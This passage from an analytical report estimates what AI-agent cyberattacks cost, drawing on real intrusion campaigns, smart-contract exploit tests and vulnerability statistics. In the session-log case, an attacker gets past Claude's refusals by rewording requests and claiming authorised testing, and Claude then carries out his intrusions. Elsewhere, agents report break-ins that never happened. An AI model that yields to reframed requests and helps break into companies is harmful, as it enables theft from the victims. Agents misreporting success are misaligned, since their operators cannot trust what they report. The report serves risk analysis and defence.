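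Epoch AI thought that Mythos Preview's main advantage in finding flaws might be that it makes fewer false reports and better judges which flaws matter. In Epoch AI's view, the model's skill at writing exploits helps because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. The model's accuracy still depends on the target. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. At three hours per report, curl's maintainers would have spent 15 hours checking all five reports to confirm that one flaw.

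Anthropic hired professional security contractors to check reports before sending them to software maintainers. By April 2026, the contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. The $20,000 cost for OpenBSD covers the runs but not this review. If a contractor spent three hours on each of 40 findings at $100 an hour, the review would add $12,000.

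Attackers can do less checking than defenders because they need only one flaw that works and don't have to rate the others or explain them to anyone. For flaws that corrupt a program's memory, software can automatically confirm that a crash is real. When Anthropic used such a tool with Opus 4.6, all 112 flaws the company reported to Mozilla were real. Flaws in a website's rules, such as who may see which account, are harder to confirm because whether something is a flaw depends on what the owner intended. MAPTA has another agent carry out each suspected attack to confirm it, but David and Gervais acknowledge that it can still report intended behaviour as a flaw.

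The model can also do work that used to require an expert. Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a working exploit by morning. They spent a few minutes typing, though they worked at the company that built the model and had its tools ready.

### When stages and routes change

Adding up stages assumes that a change in one does not affect the others, but a cheaper flaw can raise or lower the cost of later stages. If flaws cost $300 each, the attacker in the example might buy two more to get through the network, and spend $1,000 on that stage instead of $2,500. The total would fall to $2,800, making the attack 3.6 times cheaper than the original instead of 2.3 times. But if the cheap exploit is noisy and the attacker has to work twice as carefully afterwards, moving through the network would cost $5,000 and the total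 would be $6,800. A test of the exploit alone would give the same result in both cases.

The survey's cost estimates are also less reliable than they look. Only one or two experts estimated each attack, all of them worked at Google, and the published averages leave out the ranges they gave. The salary used to convert days into dollars can also change which stages count as bottlenecks. Suppose preparing the tools takes 100 working days and delivering them takes $20,000 of equipment. At $2,000 a day, roughly the rate Rodriguez and colleagues used, preparation costs $200,000 and delivery is only 9% of the total, too little to be a bottleneck. For a group that pays $200 a day, both stages cost $20,000 and delivery is half the total.

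A stage can also become a bottleneck when its own cost stays the same. In the example, studying the target always costs $500. That is 5% of the cost of the original attack but 12% of the cost of the cheaper one, so it becomes a bottleneck under the 10% rule when finding a flaw becomes cheap. A set of challenges aimed at the old bottlenecks would miss it. The experts assumed no use of AI, so researchers would need new estimates to find the bottlenecks that attackers with agents face now.

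The choice of attacks is another difficulty. Rodriguez and colleagues favoured attacks likely to benefit from AI. This is sensible for finding dangers but would exaggerate the average saving across all attacks. The survey covered attacks of exceptional impact, whose costs may be distributed quite differently from those of attacks by a small criminal group.

Attackers will also switch routes when another becomes cheaper. Suppose someone can break into a company for $7,000 by tricking an employee into giving up a password, or for $10,000 by finding a software flaw. A sensible attacker chooses the password route. If an agent cuts the cost of the software route to $4,300, the attacker switches and saves $2,700, a 1.6-fold fall in the cost of a break-in. A researcher who tracked only the password route would miss this fall, and one who tracked only the software route would overstate it as 2.3-fold.

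Inflation statisticians have the same problem when shoppers replace goods that have become expensive, so they update their baskets. Rodriguez and colleagues plan to keep revising their own basket because they expect attackers to adapt. But records of past attacks will show a new route only after attackers have started using it, so the researchers would also have to estimate the cost of routes that attackers have so far considered too expensive.

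## What real AI-run intrusions have cost

Tests and expert surveys give only indirect evidence of what criminals spend. Attackers don't publish what they spend, but an agent's scaffold records much of its work, and some attackers keep those records where other people can read them. In October 2026, an investigator used such records to estimate that a break-in during a real criminal campaign cost about $50.

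### What attackers leave behind

Investigators have worked from four kinds of record, each with its own gaps:

| Record | What it can show | What it may not show |
|---|---|---|
| Control panel left open to the internet | Targets, instructions, the agents' findings and results | Tokens used, the operator's hours |
| Session logs from an agent | Prompts, the model's reasoning, tools used, refusals | Work done without the agent, who paid for the tokens |
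| The attacker's own server | Attack tools, target lists, results, past commands | Which AI models the attacker used |
| An AI provider's account data | Prompts and tool use on that provider's models | Work done with other models, what happened to the victim |

If the records include token counts, the cost of using the model is the number of tokens multiplied by their price. Otherwise, investigators have to infer the count from the work they can see. For example, if a control panel shows an attack of 200 steps, and an agent typically uses 50,000 tokens per step, the attack would have used about 10 million tokens. Those tokens would cost $8.50 at the average price AISI paid for Claude Opus 4.6, but 12 cents at the price it paid for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An investigator who doesn't know which model was used could misjudge the cost by a factor of 70, even with the right number of tokens.

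### A hundred companies for $5,000

In September 2026 the Israeli firm Gambit Security reported on criminals who had attacked online marketplaces. On a server they had used, Gambit found several programs for running AI agents, including an open-source one called Cairn. Operators often leave the web pages that control such programs unprotected, so Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, looked for others. He describes what he found in *Inside Cairn* (2026).

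A Cairn user gives the agents a starting point and a goal. The agents post each discovery to a shared board for the others to use, and a person can add hints. Fagerland set aside panels that were empty, protected or apparently used by legitimate security testers. More than 20 others looked malicious. He linked 14 of them to one Chinese-language operation, which had more than 1,100 attack projects.

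Satter (2026) reported the case for Reuters in *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars*. The campaign against online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan began on 25 September. The operator described the preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters and left the agents to work. By mid-October the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and succeeded at sites belonging to more than 100 companies. The victims included the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins. Fagerland estimated that the campaign had used roughly $5,000 worth of tokens.

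Some of the attacks took persistence. At one large company, the agents found no weakness in the main public application, so they searched for related systems and found a less obvious one with a subtle flaw. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they could run commands on the server. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, told Reuters that unskilled attackers usually can't do this.

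Nobody has established how much data the operator took. Deere had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support information. Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a site run by a supplier. Two smaller businesses acknowledged break-ins, but the other victims Reuters contacted didn't reply. Fagerland thought the operator wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems to make money from it later. The $50 was therefore spent on getting in, and the operator may not have earned anything from that access yet.

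The number of people involved is also uncertain. Satter describes one hacker, while Fagerland's report refers to a group and a "cluster" of activity, a term investigators use for records that seem to belong together but don't identify a person. The token bill is the same either way, but three people working full time would have cost far more in labour than one person checking the results each evening.

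### Rebuilding the $50

Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) reports NorForge's estimates that projects cost about $5 each on average, including interrupted and failed ones, and that about 10% succeeded. Dividing the average cost by the success rate gives about $50 per success ($5/0.10).

Dividing the campaign's $5,000 total by 100 companies also gives $50, but this is not an independent check. NorForge had no access to the agents' actual token use, so the $5,000 is also an estimate and may be $5 multiplied by roughly a thousand projects. At $5 each, 1,200 attempts would cost $6,000, or $60 for each of 100 breaches.

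Luck adds little uncertainty because there were so many attempts. With 100 successes in 1,200 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 7% to 10%. If $5 per project is right, that implies a cost of $50 to $72 per breach.

The cost per project is much less certain. According to Satter, the campaign appeared to use a mixture of DeepSeek and Claude Code. Claude Code is a program that can also run other companies' models, as it did in Yu and colleagues' trial, so its presence doesn't show how many tokens went to Claude. Suppose a project used 100 million tokens and paid the same prices as AISI did for DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. If 5% of the tokens went to Claude, the project would cost $5.38 and a breach about $54. If 20% did, the project would cost $17.95 and a breach about $180.

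The number of successes also depends on what counts as one. Radar Digital reports that the groups using Cairn had different criteria for a completed attack. NorForge confirmed some break-ins by finding the attackers' access tools on the victims' sites, but agents sometimes report successes that never happened. If a quarter of the 100 breaches were false, each real one would have cost $67. The panels also held hundreds of passwords, keys and other secrets, but an automated checker classified only 11% as valid. The rest may have been wrong, out of date or impossible for the checker to test.

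These uncertainties make a cost in the tens or low hundreds of dollars more credible than exactly $50.

### Twenty-three hours per break-in

The main group's successful projects took slightly under 23 hours on average, according to Radar Digital. Satter says that successful intrusions "typically" took around 23 hours, but an average can differ widely from a typical time. For example, if nine intrusions took ten hours each and one took 140, the average would be 23 hours.

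The figure is clock time, so it may include periods when a project was waiting for a model or for its turn to run. It also covers only successful projects. If failed projects took equally long, 1,200 projects would have needed 27,600 hours, or more than three years if run one after another. To fit them into three weeks, the operator would have had to run about 55 at a time, or roughly four on each of the 14 panels, which software can easily do but one person cannot.

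A project that costs $5 and runs for 23 hours costs only about 22 cents an hour, roughly a fiftieth of what GPT-6 Astra cost per hour on AISI's Zero Energy range. Cheap models or long waits could explain the difference. Successful projects may also have cost more than the $5 average, or NorForge's estimate may be too low.

### Fourteen companies and vague prompts

Session logs are better evidence than control panels of the skill an attacker needed. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes logs that researchers at OALABS (Open Analysis) examined. The attacker had copied Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex onto a server he had broken into. The server's owner discovered him, downloaded his whole working directory and gave it to the researchers. The directory held more than 1,000 agent sessions, including his prompts, the tools the agents used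 and the models' private reasoning.

The sessions documented break-ins at 14 or more companies. The attacker did almost all the hacking through Claude, often with instructions as vague as "recon this", which asks for a survey of a target without saying what to look for. Claude found exposed services, identified possible flaws, wrote the code to exploit them and collected data. OALABS concluded that he needed the right framing for his prompts more than expertise. He usually claimed to be doing authorised security testing or research.

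Refusals did little to hinder the attacker. The logs contained ten refusals for policy violations, nine from Claude and one from Codex, or about one for every 100 sessions. He got around most of them by rewording the request. Most came when he asked how to make money from stolen data. He eventually got a list of suggestions, but nothing in the logs confirms that he earned anything.

A vague prompt shows that the agent didn't need more detailed instructions for that step. It doesn't prove that the writer is unskilled, because an expert might also type two words if they were enough. Part of the evidence that this attacker lacked skill is that he asked Claude to edit a résumé containing his full name and later revealed his home internet address to it. A more skilled attacker might have broken into the same companies without giving investigators his identity.

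The logs contain about 70 sessions for each breached company. This is a rough measure of effort, because sessions vary in length and some had nothing to do with hacking. Converting the figure to dollars would require token counts, but the attacker himself may have paid close to nothing, because his copy of Claude Code had belonged to a software developer and his directory contained other stolen copies.

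The case shows that someone with little apparent skill can break into companies with an AI agent's help, but not how often such people succeed. The fourteen companies had weak security, so their networks may have been much easier to enter than those in controlled trials.

### Campaigns with more human work

Other campaigns in 2026 used agents for different shares of the work. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes three exposed server environments that the security company TrendAI examined:

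| Campaign | Role of AI | Recorded scale or duration |
|---|---|---|
| First | 44 agents covered the process from studying targets to writing reports | At least 19 organisations in a short period in October |
| Second | A language model helped a human operator plan and build tools | 24 days in August and September |
| Third | AI helped an experienced operator write tools and scripts | At least six campaigns from January to October |

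The first campaign was the most automated, and each of the 19 organisations had a report in the same format. But TrendAI says only that the platform subjected these organisations to "validation activity", meaning that it tested whether suspected weaknesses were real. Dividing the campaign's cost by 19 would therefore give the cost of examining an organisation, which could be far below the cost of breaking into one. In the NorForge case, confusing these two costs would give a figure of $5 instead of $50.

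The 24 days of the second campaign are also hard to compare with NorForge's 23 hours, which is the time it took to reach the goal at a single target. The 24 days cover a whole campaign, in which at least one intrusion led to the theft of property records, business records, passwords and email data. That figure doesn't show how many hours anyone worked.

Gambit's cases provide stronger evidence of harm but less information about cost. According to Satter, Gambit found in August that Russian-speaking extortionists had used Cursor, an AI programming tool, to break into seven organisations. The marketplace campaign that Gambit reported in September breached 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 credit card records. Attacks like these include work that the $50 figure may leave out, such as finding and copying valuable data.

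Agents have not replaced all skilled attackers. TrendAI's third operator had established methods for automating attacks and used AI only to develop tools. Switching to agents might save little at first for someone with working tools and years of practice.

### Scoring the skill of malicious users

Anthropic can observe many more attackers than an investigator with a few open panels, although it sees only their use of Claude. Guru and colleagues gave each of the 832 banned accounts in their study an AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) from 0 to 100. An account can get up to 35 points for the threat posed by the user (including intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection), up to 35 for how much the model could contribute to the harm, and up to 30 for actual or possible consequences.

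Claude grades the user's technical sophistication from the prompts and tool use. It considers the expertise the work requires, the user's skill, whether the tools are custom-made and how deep the abilities go. These factors can conflict when an agent does the work. If an unskilled user types a vague request and Claude responds with a complex attack, the work requires expertise that the user doesn't have. A grader that doesn't separate the expertise required from the user's own may credit the user with the model's skill.

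Guru and colleagues found that technical sophistication was only weakly related to the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for roughly 8% of the variation in the other components. Removing skill from the score hardly changed the ranking and left the top six accounts in the same order. The number of attack techniques was an equally weak guide to the score. The Chinese group behind the 2025 espionage campaign received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk users had more than 30. The group differed in using a scaffold that let Claude carry out one stage after another, though people directed the final removal of data.

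This is evidence that an attacker's skill is now a poor guide to how much danger AI adds, but the way Anthropic selected the accounts could exaggerate the result. If Anthropic notices only users who are skilled, make dangerous requests, or both, the sample would leave out unskilled users with minor requests. The less skilled users in the sample would mostly be there because their requests were dangerous, so skill and danger would seem less closely related than they are among all malicious users.

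Other observations suggest that the user's own knowledge still matters. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* groups attackers and researchers by what they use AI for, and reports that sophistication varies widely within each group, depending on what the users know.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of Anthropic's study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The risk score can't be converted into a cost because it is based on harm and the model's contribution. An attacker who spent $10,000 on failed attempts could score lower than one who spent $50 and caused serious damage.

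### Costs missing from the records

NorForge's estimate covers tokens but leaves out the operator's hours, the servers and any earlier campaigns that failed before anybody was watching. The operator also seems to have built an automated system for supplying targets, which would have taken more work. One typical task in *Inside Cairn* describes a list of shopping sites chosen by country and number of visitors, where software had already checked that customers could place orders.

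None of these amounts is known, but invented ones show how much they might matter:

| Missing cost | Assumed amount | Added cost for each of 100 breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | 2 hours a day for 21 days at $50 an hour | $21 |
| Building the system | 80 hours at $50 an hour | $40 |
| Servers | $20 for each of 14 panels | $3 |
| Earlier failures | Another $5,000 in tokens | $50 |
| Total | | $114 |

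With these additions, a breach would cost about $164 instead of $50, but the campaign would still be cheap. To match the higher figure, a professional paid $100 an hour would have to work through 12 sites and break into one of them, all in about an hour and 40 minutes.

Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, quotes the computer scientist Varun Chandrasekaran as saying that agents work at a "fraction of the cost of human attackers". That is very probably true of this campaign, although nobody has measured what human attackers would have spent attacking the same sites.

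Stolen accounts can make the attacker's cost lower than the estimate. Forlini also describes an October attack on OpenCode, an AI programming platform, whose founder said that an autonomous model had been attacking its systems for 48 hours without a break. The attackers got into the accounts of 1.4% of users and spent their money. Some lost as much as $1,700, enough to pay for 34 break-ins at $50 each. TrendAI's second campaign also sought cheap AI capacity by attacking services that run models. In such attacks, token counts still measure the computing used, but the victims may have paid for it.

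### Careless attackers are easier to find

Researchers learned of nearly all these cases because an attacker made a mistake. NorForge found unprotected panels, TrendAI examined exposed servers, and OALABS received logs the attacker had left on someone else's machine. Fagerland saw no obvious state-sponsored activity on the Cairn panels, but pointed out that state groups presumably know how to secure their panels.

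This selection probably makes attackers look less skilled than they are on average. Its effect on cost is harder to predict. The $50 could be too low or too high for a careful operator, who may pay more for separate servers and slower, quieter attacks but may also have better tools that reduce failures.

Large operations are also more likely to be discovered than small ones. Suppose each panel has an independent 10% chance of being open when a researcher looks. An operator with one panel then has a 10% chance of being discovered, while an operator with 14 has a 77% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁴). Published cases would therefore overrepresent large operators, who spread their fixed costs over many targets. A beginner who tries three websites, fails and gives up is unlikely to appear in a report, so the average cost of a success across all attackers could be higher than the published cases suggest.

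AI providers could correct part of this bias by counting the tokens of customers who keep their panels secure. They would need help from victims to learn which attacks succeeded. Attackers who run open-weight models on private machines would still be missing from the data unless they left a panel open.

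## From the cost of an attack to the risk of attacks

A $50 break-in is worth making only if the attacker can get more than $50 out of it. The cost of an attack determines who can afford it, but the damage also depends on what the targets are worth, how many people decide to attack them and how easily the attackers can turn access into money.

### When an attack pays

Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, V the money a success brings in and c the cost of the attempt. After a success, the attacker pays k to cash out, for example by negotiating a ransom and laundering it. Each attempt also has an expected cost r, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by what the attacker would lose. The attack pays when

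pV > c + pk + r.

Dividing by p gives the lowest value at which a target is worth attacking:

V > c/p + k + r/p.

The term c/p is the expected cost per success. Suppose an attempt costs $20 and succeeds 10% of the time, and cashing out costs $700. Suppose also that one attempt in 10,000 leads to an arrest, which the attacker would pay $100,000 to avoid, so r is $10. The target must then be worth more than $200 + $700 + $100 = $1,000. If a cheaper agent cuts the cost of an attempt to $2, this minimum falls only to $820. If the agent instead succeeds twice as often at the original $20, the minimum falls to $850, partly because fewer attempts per success mean fewer chances of arrest.

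*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* argues that attackers can fail many times and still profit if each attempt is cheap. For example, if an attempt costs $1 and a success leaves $1,000 after cashing out, the attacker breaks even at a success rate of 0.1%. If the risk of arrest adds an expected cost of $10 per attempt, the break-even rate rises to 1.1%. When tokens are this cheap, the fear of arrest may restrain attackers more than the cost of tokens does. Attackers in a country that doesn't prosecute such crimes can almost ignore the risk of arrest.

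### How many targets become worthwhile

There are usually more small targets than large ones, so lowering the minimum value at which a target is worth attacking can add many new victims. Suppose the number of targets worth more than v dollars is 10 million divided by v. Then 1,000 targets are worth more than $10,000, and 10,000 are worth more than $1,000. In this example, a tenfold fall in an attacker's total cost makes ten times as many targets worth attacking.

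Cashing out can shrink this effect. In the table, the cost of breaking in, including the risk of arrest, falls from $10,000 to $1,000 per success, while the cost of cashing out stays the same:

| Cost of cashing out | Minimum value before | Minimum value after | Worthwhile targets before | Worthwhile targets after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10,000 | $1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10-fold |
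| $1,000 | $11,000 | $2,000 | 909 | 5,000 | 5.5-fold |
| $10,000 | $20,000 | $11,000 | 500 | 909 | 1.8-fold |
| $100,000 | $110,000 | $101,000 | 91 | 99 | 1.1-fold |

If cashing out accounts for half the original total, even free break-ins could only double the number of worthwhile targets.

Each new target is also worth less. In the first row, the 9,000 targets that become worthwhile have a combined value of about $23 million, the same as the 900 targets worth between $10,000 and $100,000. The number of possible victims therefore grows much faster than the money attackers can take from them. Victims' losses may grow faster than attackers' income, however, since a small company can spend far more on restoring its systems than a criminal earns from the attack.

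These results depend on the assumed distribution of target values. If the number of targets worth at least v were inversely proportional to the square root of v, a tenfold cut in total cost would make only 3.2 times as many targets worth attacking. If it were inversely proportional to the square of v, the same cut would make 100 times as many worth attacking.

Making one step of an attack cheaper does not always lead to more attacks, as phishing shows. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone could write fluent fraudulent emails at almost no cost. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, checked whether phishing then increased. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed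 to the closure of a service that gave away web domains. Phishers may therefore have depended more on free domains than on cheap writing, although Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that criminals may just have been slow to adopt the new tools.

The researcher Cormac Herley has argued that scammers make their emails suspicious on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. Answering replies takes time, and people who have doubts are unlikely to pay. A more convincing email could therefore bring in more replies but less profit.

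### A test with costs and income in dollars

For most software, nobody knows what an attacker could earn from a flaw, but smart contracts are an exception. These programs hold and transfer money on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and their code is usually public. A flaw can let an attacker take the money directly. In a project for Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues had AI agents attack copies of smart contracts on simulated blockchains and counted the money the agents would have stolen.

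In October 2025 the researchers looked for profitable flaws that nobody had reported. They started with 9.4 million contracts deployed over six months and kept those that met several conditions, such as published code and at least $1,000 available for trading. This left 2,849 contracts. GPT-5 examined each one once, for a total of $3,476, and found two new flaws worth $3,694:

| | Per run | Per flaw found | Whole search |
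|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of using the model | $1.22 | $1,738 | $3,476 |
| Simulated income | $1.30 | $1,847 | $3,694 |
| Difference | $0.08 | $109 | $218 |

The chance of success was only 0.07% per contract, just enough for the search to make a profit. That profit was small, at $218, and depended on luck, because the search would have lost money if it had missed either of the two flaws. With only two successes, the 95% confidence interval for the cost per flaw runs from roughly $480 to $14,000. The figures also leave out human work, money laundering and the risk of arrest. At $50 an hour, less than four and a half hours of work would use up the profit.

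A lower price could make the same search much more attractive. If the model cost half as much, the profit would rise ninefold, from $218 to $1,956. Xiao and colleagues expect costs to fall, and they call their cost estimate a rough upper limit because attackers could screen out more of the contracts that have no flaws. They also found that successful exploits needed about 70% fewer tokens after four generations of Claude models, and concluded that the same budget would now buy 3.4 times as many successful exploits. This conclusion holds only if failed runs have become shorter too, since all but two of GPT-5's 2,849 runs found nothing.

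Other people also found the two flaws. While the researchers were arranging to rescue the funds at risk from one flaw, an anonymous volunteer recovered the money and returned it to its owners. Four days after the agent found the other flaw, a real attacker used it to steal about $1,000. If ten attackers each paid $3,476 for the same search, they would spend almost $35,000 competing for $3,694. Cheap searches can therefore attract so many attackers that most of them lose money, but the contracts' owners still lose their funds.

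The researchers also ran ten models on 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. The models had up to eight attempts at each contract and together exploited 207, for $550.1 million in simulated theft. These results can't show whether attacks would be profitable, because the researchers chose contracts known to have flaws. They looked separately at 34 contracts exploited after the models' training data ended, to exclude cases the models might have seen in training. Three models together exploited 19 of these, for up to $4.6 million in simulated theft.

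Xiao and colleagues prefer to measure agents by dollars taken rather than success rates, because two agents can exploit the same flaw and take very different amounts. In one case GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus 4.5 also drained other pools of money that the flaw affected. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks* expects something similar in ordinary break-ins, where agents could read a victim's files and choose the most profitable way to exploit them. Under the distribution assumed above, doubling what attackers earn from every target would double the number worth attacking, just as halving all their costs would.

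But totals in dollars depend heavily on a few large thefts. Two of the 19 flaws accounted for 92% of the money, so the researchers' finding that income doubled every 1.3 months mostly reflects when models learned to exploit those two contracts. The amount stolen depended mostly on how much money a contract held and had almost no correlation with the complexity of its code. A test that measures only how difficult an attack a model can manage therefore wouldn't show how much money the model could steal.

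### Protection by scarcity

Many organisations are safe from expert attackers only because the experts are busy with more valuable targets. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* calls this "attacker scarcity" and gives the example of a software company with 50 employees, which faces little risk of an expert attack aimed specifically at it, even if its defences are poor.

A shortage of expert attackers can protect a company even when attacking it would be profitable. Suppose 100 expert teams can each make ten attacks a year. In the distribution used above, 1,000 targets are worth more than $10,000, which is enough to take up all of the teams' attacks. A company worth $2,000 to an attacker is then safe, even if breaking into it costs only $500, because a team would have to give up a better target to attack it. If agents let each team make 100 attacks a year, the teams can reach all 10,000 targets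 worth more than $1,000, including this company, even if breaking into it still costs $500.

Irregular points out that an agent can have this effect just by speeding up the stages where attackers used to wait for an expert, without running the whole attack. The change would affect large organisations too, since they plan for a limited number of serious attacks. If attackers cause more alarms than analysts can investigate, a real intrusion is more likely to go unnoticed. Cheaper attacks could therefore become more likely to succeed as well as more common.

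However, small organisations have never been safe from crime in general. The ransomware crew that Murray and colleagues modelled attacks fairly small companies without AI. Scarcity mainly protected such companies from attacks tailored to each one. The campaign that broke into more than 100 companies for roughly $50 each suggests that this protection is weakening, at least for online shops.

The shortage may also move to another part of the business. If a criminal group can break into 1,000 companies a year but has enough negotiators for only 50, breaking in more cheaply won't bring it many more ransoms until AI agents can negotiate too.

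### Attacks that are possible but don't happen

Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that evaluators often treat a capability as a risk. Risk analysts normally identify a hazard, then estimate how often it will occur and how much harm it will do. A capability test identifies the hazard and provides part of the frequency estimate. It doesn't show whether attackers will adopt the tool, which ones will, or what damage they will cause.

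Research on image recognition illustrates their concern. A 2013 paper showed that tiny, calculated changes to a picture could make an AI system misidentify it, and thousands of later papers studied the problem. Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of a criminal using the method to cause harm in a working system. People who wanted to fool cameras used simpler tricks, such as wearing a mask.

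Their evidence that attackers had been slow to adopt language models is out of date, since agents have run real intrusions from start to finish. Their argument about measurement still holds, but it partly supports measuring cost. They give four reasons for attackers to adopt a tool, and three of them are lower cost, the ability to attack many targets at once and little need for expertise. They also recommend that evaluations include economic measures. Cost per success would still not reflect the fourth reason, the ability to evade defences, unless the test included defences.

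Records of software flaws offer a way to check whether easier attacks have led to more attacks. The security company VulnCheck (2026) found exploit code for more than 10,000 of the flaws published in 2025, about a fifth of the total. The number had grown partly because people used AI to write such code, though much of what they produced didn't work. By the end of the year, attackers were known to have used only 1% of that year's flaws.

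VulnCheck also keeps a list of all flaws, old and new, that attackers have used. The table shows how many it added in each period and how that compares with the number of flaws published:

| Period | Flaws newly known to be exploited | Compared with all flaws published |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | | 2.7% |
| First half of 2025 | | 1.9% |
| All of 2025 | 884 | 1.8% |
| First half of 2026 | 495 | 1.4% |
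| 1 January to 13 November 2026 | 1,363 | 1.4% |

The November figures come from Cornelißen (2026), who reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the number of flaws published in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. The number of exploited flaws rose by less, because the share of published flaws that were exploited, though steady within 2026, was lower than in 2025. By mid-November, the number of exploited flaws was 1.5 times the total for 2025, and at the same pace it would reach about 1.8 times by the end of December.

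Google's threat researchers use a narrower count but found a similar rise. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that they recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. They attributed the increase mainly to attackers quickly exploiting dangerous flaws that were already public. In one case, an AI agent run by a security company found a flaw in widely used remote-access software, and six groups of attackers were exploiting it within a week of its disclosure.

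VulnCheck's own figures imply that it added about 83 exploited flaws a month in the first half of the year and about 190 a month after that. Attackers may have sped up, or VulnCheck may have added a backlog of older cases. Garrity (2026) wrote *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* before most of this increase and concluded that the evidence so far showed a "real but modest" effect of AI. He noted that about 200 flaws were exploited within a month of publication, hardly more than in earlier periods, and warned that evidence of exploitation often appears long after a flaw becomes public.

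The share is a poor measure of whether attackers are keeping up. The total has grown partly because more organisations can now register flaws, so Zero Day Clock deliberately does not calculate the share. The count of exploited flaws includes each flaw once, whether attackers use it against one company or 10,000, and mistakes in a company's own website usually don't appear in the public catalogue. If cheap agents mainly let criminals use the same flaws against more victims, these figures would barely change.

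Garrity also examined 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for other flaws. This is evidence that flaws found with AI aren't especially attractive to attackers. The data can't show how many flaws attackers find with AI, because attackers have no reason to report them.

### Spies, saboteurs and defenders

The profit condition describes criminals better than governments. A spy agency that would pay $1 million to read a ministry's email will attack it whether the break-in costs $50 or $50,000. A saboteur who wants to shut down a power station isn't trying to make money from it. For these attackers, whether a model enables attacks that were too difficult before matters more than whether it saves them money.

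The skilled labor an attack requires can still affect how many targets a government attacks, because governments also have a limited number of skilled people. The Chinese group that used Claude in 2025 left only a few decisions to its human operators. An agency with unlimited money but only 50 good hackers might gain more from AI agents than a criminal who can hire freely.

Defenders' costs fall as well. In the smart-contract test, an attacker had to pay for 2,849 runs to find two flaws, while the owner of either contract could have found its flaw for about $1.22, the price of one run. If owners ran these checks and repaired nine flaws in ten, an attacker would need ten times as many runs to find each flaw. A tenfold fall in the price of a run would then leave the attacker's cost per flaw unchanged at $1,738.

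Finding a flaw helps only if somebody repairs it. Xiao and colleagues got no answer from the developers of one contract and found no way to reach the developer of the other. Even the maintainers of active projects can be short of time. Cornelißen reports that curl's maintainers received so many reports, many from people using AI, that in October 2026 they began handling all but the most serious ones in public. This lets more people help with repairs, but attackers can read the reports too.

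Irregular thinks attackers gain more than defenders from the same improvement, because an attacker can choose the weakest point while a defender has to protect every point. This argument is most convincing for an organisation with many old systems and few staff. A software company that can check every change before release may gain more than its attackers do.

Governments have begun to consider how easily an attack can be repeated. A June 2026 directive from the US cybersecurity agency sets deadlines for federal bodies to repair flaws. The deadline depends on whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, how much control they would gain and whether they could automate the whole attack. In the worst case, federal bodies have three days to make the repair.

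### From uplift to expected losses

A risk model combines these considerations into an estimate of yearly damage. Murray and colleagues, who include researchers from the AI risk organisation SaferAI, built nine such models, covering attackers from amateur phishers to state spies. Each model uses the same basic formula:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

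Suppose 100 crews each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $200,000 of damage. The expected loss is $20 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by half, the loss rises about fivefold, to about $101 million.

The researchers estimate an attack's chance of success by dividing the attack into steps, such as gaining entry and moving through the network. They assume an attacker must complete every step, so they multiply the chances of completing each one. If an attack has seven steps and AI raises the chance of completing each one from 80% to 90%, the chance of completing the attack rises from 21% to 48%.

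The estimates come from four stages of work:

1. The researchers estimated each factor without AI from past incidents, police and industry data and published case studies. An expert reviewed each model.
2. They chose two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, a set of real flaws for which companies had paid rewards, and ranked the tasks by difficulty.
3. Experts estimated what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given task. They gave a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value and their confidence in that range, then discussed their answers and estimated again.
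4. A computer drew thousands of random values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them, which produced a range of possible losses.

Most of the guesswork is in the third stage. There are no data on how many more criminals would attempt ransomware if an AI system could solve a particular hacking puzzle. The experts agreed more about the chances of success than about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. Their disagreement about those last three quantities grew as the tasks became harder. One expert apparently ignored the figure without AI and gave an estimate three times lower. Another gave the same answer for every task.

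Errors in the factors also multiply. In the example above, if the true increase in each factor is between 1.2-fold and twofold, the total loss could rise from twofold to 16-fold.

Only nine of the 43 invited experts took part, and they worked on one risk model, for ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For the other risk models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five different experts. On the ransomware model, its estimates of success rates were close to the human experts', but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The resulting increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

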